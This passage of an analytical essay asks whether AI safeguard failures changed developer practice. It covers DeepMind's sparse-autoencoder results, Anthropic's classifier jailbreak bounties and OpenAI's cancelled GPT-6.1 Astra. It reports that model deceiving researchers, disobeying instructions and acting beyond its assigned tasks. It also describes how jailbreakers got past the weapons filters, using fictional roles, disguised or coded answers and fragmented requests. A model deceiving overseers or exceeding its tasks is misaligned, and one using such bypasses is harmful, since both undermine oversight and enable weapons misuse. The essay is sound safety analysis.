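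The team decided to make basic research on SAEs a lower priority and to work on other approaches, such as studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It said SAEs could still help investigate puzzling behavior, but it doubted that they would transform the field and suspected that the field had invested too much in them.

Published negative results contributed to this decision. Smith and colleagues say they would not have changed direction based on their own result alone, and they cite disappointing findings from several other groups. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), for example, found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs even at tasks that had seemed to suit SAEs, such as finding flaws in a dataset. The two groups were not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects.

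Kantamneni's group had also wanted SAEs to succeed. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong enough simple method for comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that there were "surprisingly few negative results" about SAEs when the group began. Other researchers may have had similar disappointments and not written them up.

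### Was the test fair to SAEs?

Readers of DeepMind's post raised two main objections. One reader argued that the test favored the probe. Researchers train a probe on labeled examples of the concept they want to find, while an SAE receives no labels and is supposed to discover the concepts the model uses. The model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the researchers' labels. If so, an SAE could describe the model accurately and still score worse. The reader suggested testing whether SAEs could predict the model's behavior, such as whether it would refuse a request.

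This is a good objection to concluding that SAEs describe models badly, but it does little to defend them as a practical way of catching harmful requests, which is what the team was testing. Smith and colleagues also admit that they are now less sure that even a perfect SAE should have won.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks thought the team should look elsewhere for the value of SAEs. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues had used SAEs to stop an occupation classifier from relying on gender. They did this without examples that separated gender from occupation, which a probe would need. Marks conceded that simply deleting certain words also worked well on that task, which made it weaker evidence for SAEs. Another participant doubted that such examples would often be unavailable in practice, because developers willing to put in the effort could usually create them.

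The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026. Researchers have continued to develop SAEs, for example to steer what a model writes, and are still asking whether features that people find easier to interpret are also more useful. DeepMind's other finding, that linear probes take little compute and work surprisingly well, has been less controversial. By January 2026 Anthropic had built such probes into its defense against jailbreaks.

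### Anthropic invites the public to break its classifiers

Anthropic had developed that defense to keep people from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The original paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes two filters, one for the user's messages and one for the model's answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

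In the first test, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. They could win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning here one method that worked on all ten questions, but nobody found one. Willison criticized this goal because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap.

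The version in that test was too expensive to run and refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical one. In February 2025 it invited the public to attack the new version for a week. This time, the task was to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but then four participants did. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

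The participants succeeded mostly by disguising the model's answers from the output filter or by giving the model a fictional role. The defense did much worse by Willison's stricter standard. All 339 people in Anthropic's count got past the first question, although Anthropic may have counted only people who did.

Anthropic notes that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, but in a real product it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

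The results of the two tests are compatible. Participants in the public test spent about 3,700 hours and found one clearly universal jailbreak. If people find such jailbreaks at random at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in the earlier test's 3,000 hours is *e*<sup>−3000/3700</sup>, or about 44%. So even if the two versions were equally strong, the earlier result could easily have been luck. This calculation ignores differences in the questions and in the participants' skill.

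### What the next versions changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic redesigned the system after further testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could get past the input filter by scattering a harmful request among harmless-looking pieces. They could get past the output filter by having the model answer in a kind of code that made sense only to someone who had read the question.

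Anthropic therefore replaced the two filters with one that reads the answer together with the question. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. A serious weakness was an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system's rate was less than half the old one's, but the counts are small. If both systems were equally strong, a result at least this favorable to the new one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

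The new filter cost about 50% more to run, so Anthropic put a smaller filter in front of it to pick out suspicious conversations. Testers found five serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries to this version, almost the same rate as before. None of the testers in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak, but the paper mentions, only in a footnote, that experts outside the program did, with a lot of work and automated tools.

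The latest version uses a linear probe as the first check, which needs little extra computation because it reads numbers the model has already calculated. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the original system, and added far less computation. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of testing, but the public spent longer than that on the earlier version before finding one.

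Even successful jailbreaks can leave an attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. The model answered 74% correctly without a jailbreak, 32% with one and 49% with the other. A jailbreak that gets past the filter may therefore be of limited use to someone who needs expert help, though the gap between the two suggests that better ones are possible.

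It isn't clear how much the public test contributed to these changes. Its participants had disguised answers in much the same way as the later testers, and Anthropic had promised to use what it learned. But Cunningham and colleagues credit "additional testing" for uncovering the weaknesses, and they also had other reasons to redesign the system: the original was expensive and blocked too many harmless requests.

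### OpenAI cancels a release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of its behavior in internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

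OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The New York Times gave the same reason, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

Training a model to be honest and follow instructions is also a defense. Here it hadn't worked well enough, and OpenAI found that out before the public could use the model, without needing anyone outside the company to break it.

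The decision was probably a considerable sacrifice for OpenAI, since people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than its predecessor at working without help. But the company was in a good position to wait. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, according to Gangwar. The Fable 5 shutdown may also have influenced the decision, though nothing in the coverage confirms this. A canceled release from a company with no other new product would be stronger evidence of a change in what developers do.

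In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The release alone doesn't show whether the company had fixed the problems or how close GPT-6.1 had come to passing. To learn much from the case, other developers would need to know the tests, the scores and the minimum OpenAI required.

### Did publication make the difference?

The four cases differ in who found the problem and in whether the developer acted before or after the public learned of it.

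| Case | Who found the problem | What changed | Was the problem public first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and prompt injection | Google DeepMind | Continuous adaptive testing, and training on successful attacks | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | Google DeepMind and other research groups | The team gave SAE research a lower priority | Partly, through other groups' papers |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Members of the public, then Anthropic's testers | A filter that reads question and answer together, and later a cheap probe | Yes, but later tests also contributed |
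| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No release | No |

Internal findings seem to have influenced developers more than published ones. A developer that runs its own test can examine every detail, knows the result applies to its own model and doesn't have to wait for a paper. A published failure usually concerns another company's model or an academic prototype, so a developer can easily decide that it doesn't apply.

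Published failures seem to have influenced work on SAEs the most. That work was research, so teams could change direction without withdrawing anything from customers. Several groups also reported similar results within a few months, and a single negative paper would probably have had less effect.

It is harder to tell whether the four cases changed anyone else's behavior. OpenAI now tunes attacks against its own agent, much as Google DeepMind does, but adaptive testing is older than both programs. Anthropic adopted linear probes after DeepMind praised them, but Cunningham and colleagues cite five other papers, not DeepMind's post, when they introduce the technique. In both cases, one company may have learned from the other, or both may have drawn on the same earlier research.

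We also can't use these cases to estimate how often developers respond to failures, because companies have more reason to publicize a failure when they can announce a solution with it. Suppose 100 developers each find that a safeguard has failed, and only 20 act on it. If half of those 20 publish the failure, but only 5% of the other 80 do, the public hears about ten developers that acted and four that didn't. In the published cases, about 71% of developers responded, but the true figure is 20%. There are less flattering cases too, such as AI-text detectors, which many schools kept using after bad results.

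The public record could also understate how much published failures influence developers. A company may read about a broken defense and remove it from a product without saying so, particularly if an announcement would reveal that customers had been relying on it.

Researchers could get better evidence by starting with the failures instead of the changes. They could find out which companies were using each of the twelve defenses that Nasr's group broke in October 2025, then check a year later whether those companies had dropped it, repaired it or backed it up with a stronger defense. They could find part of the answer in archived documentation for products such as Spotlighting and Google's Model Armor. For the rest, the companies would have to say what they changed and when.
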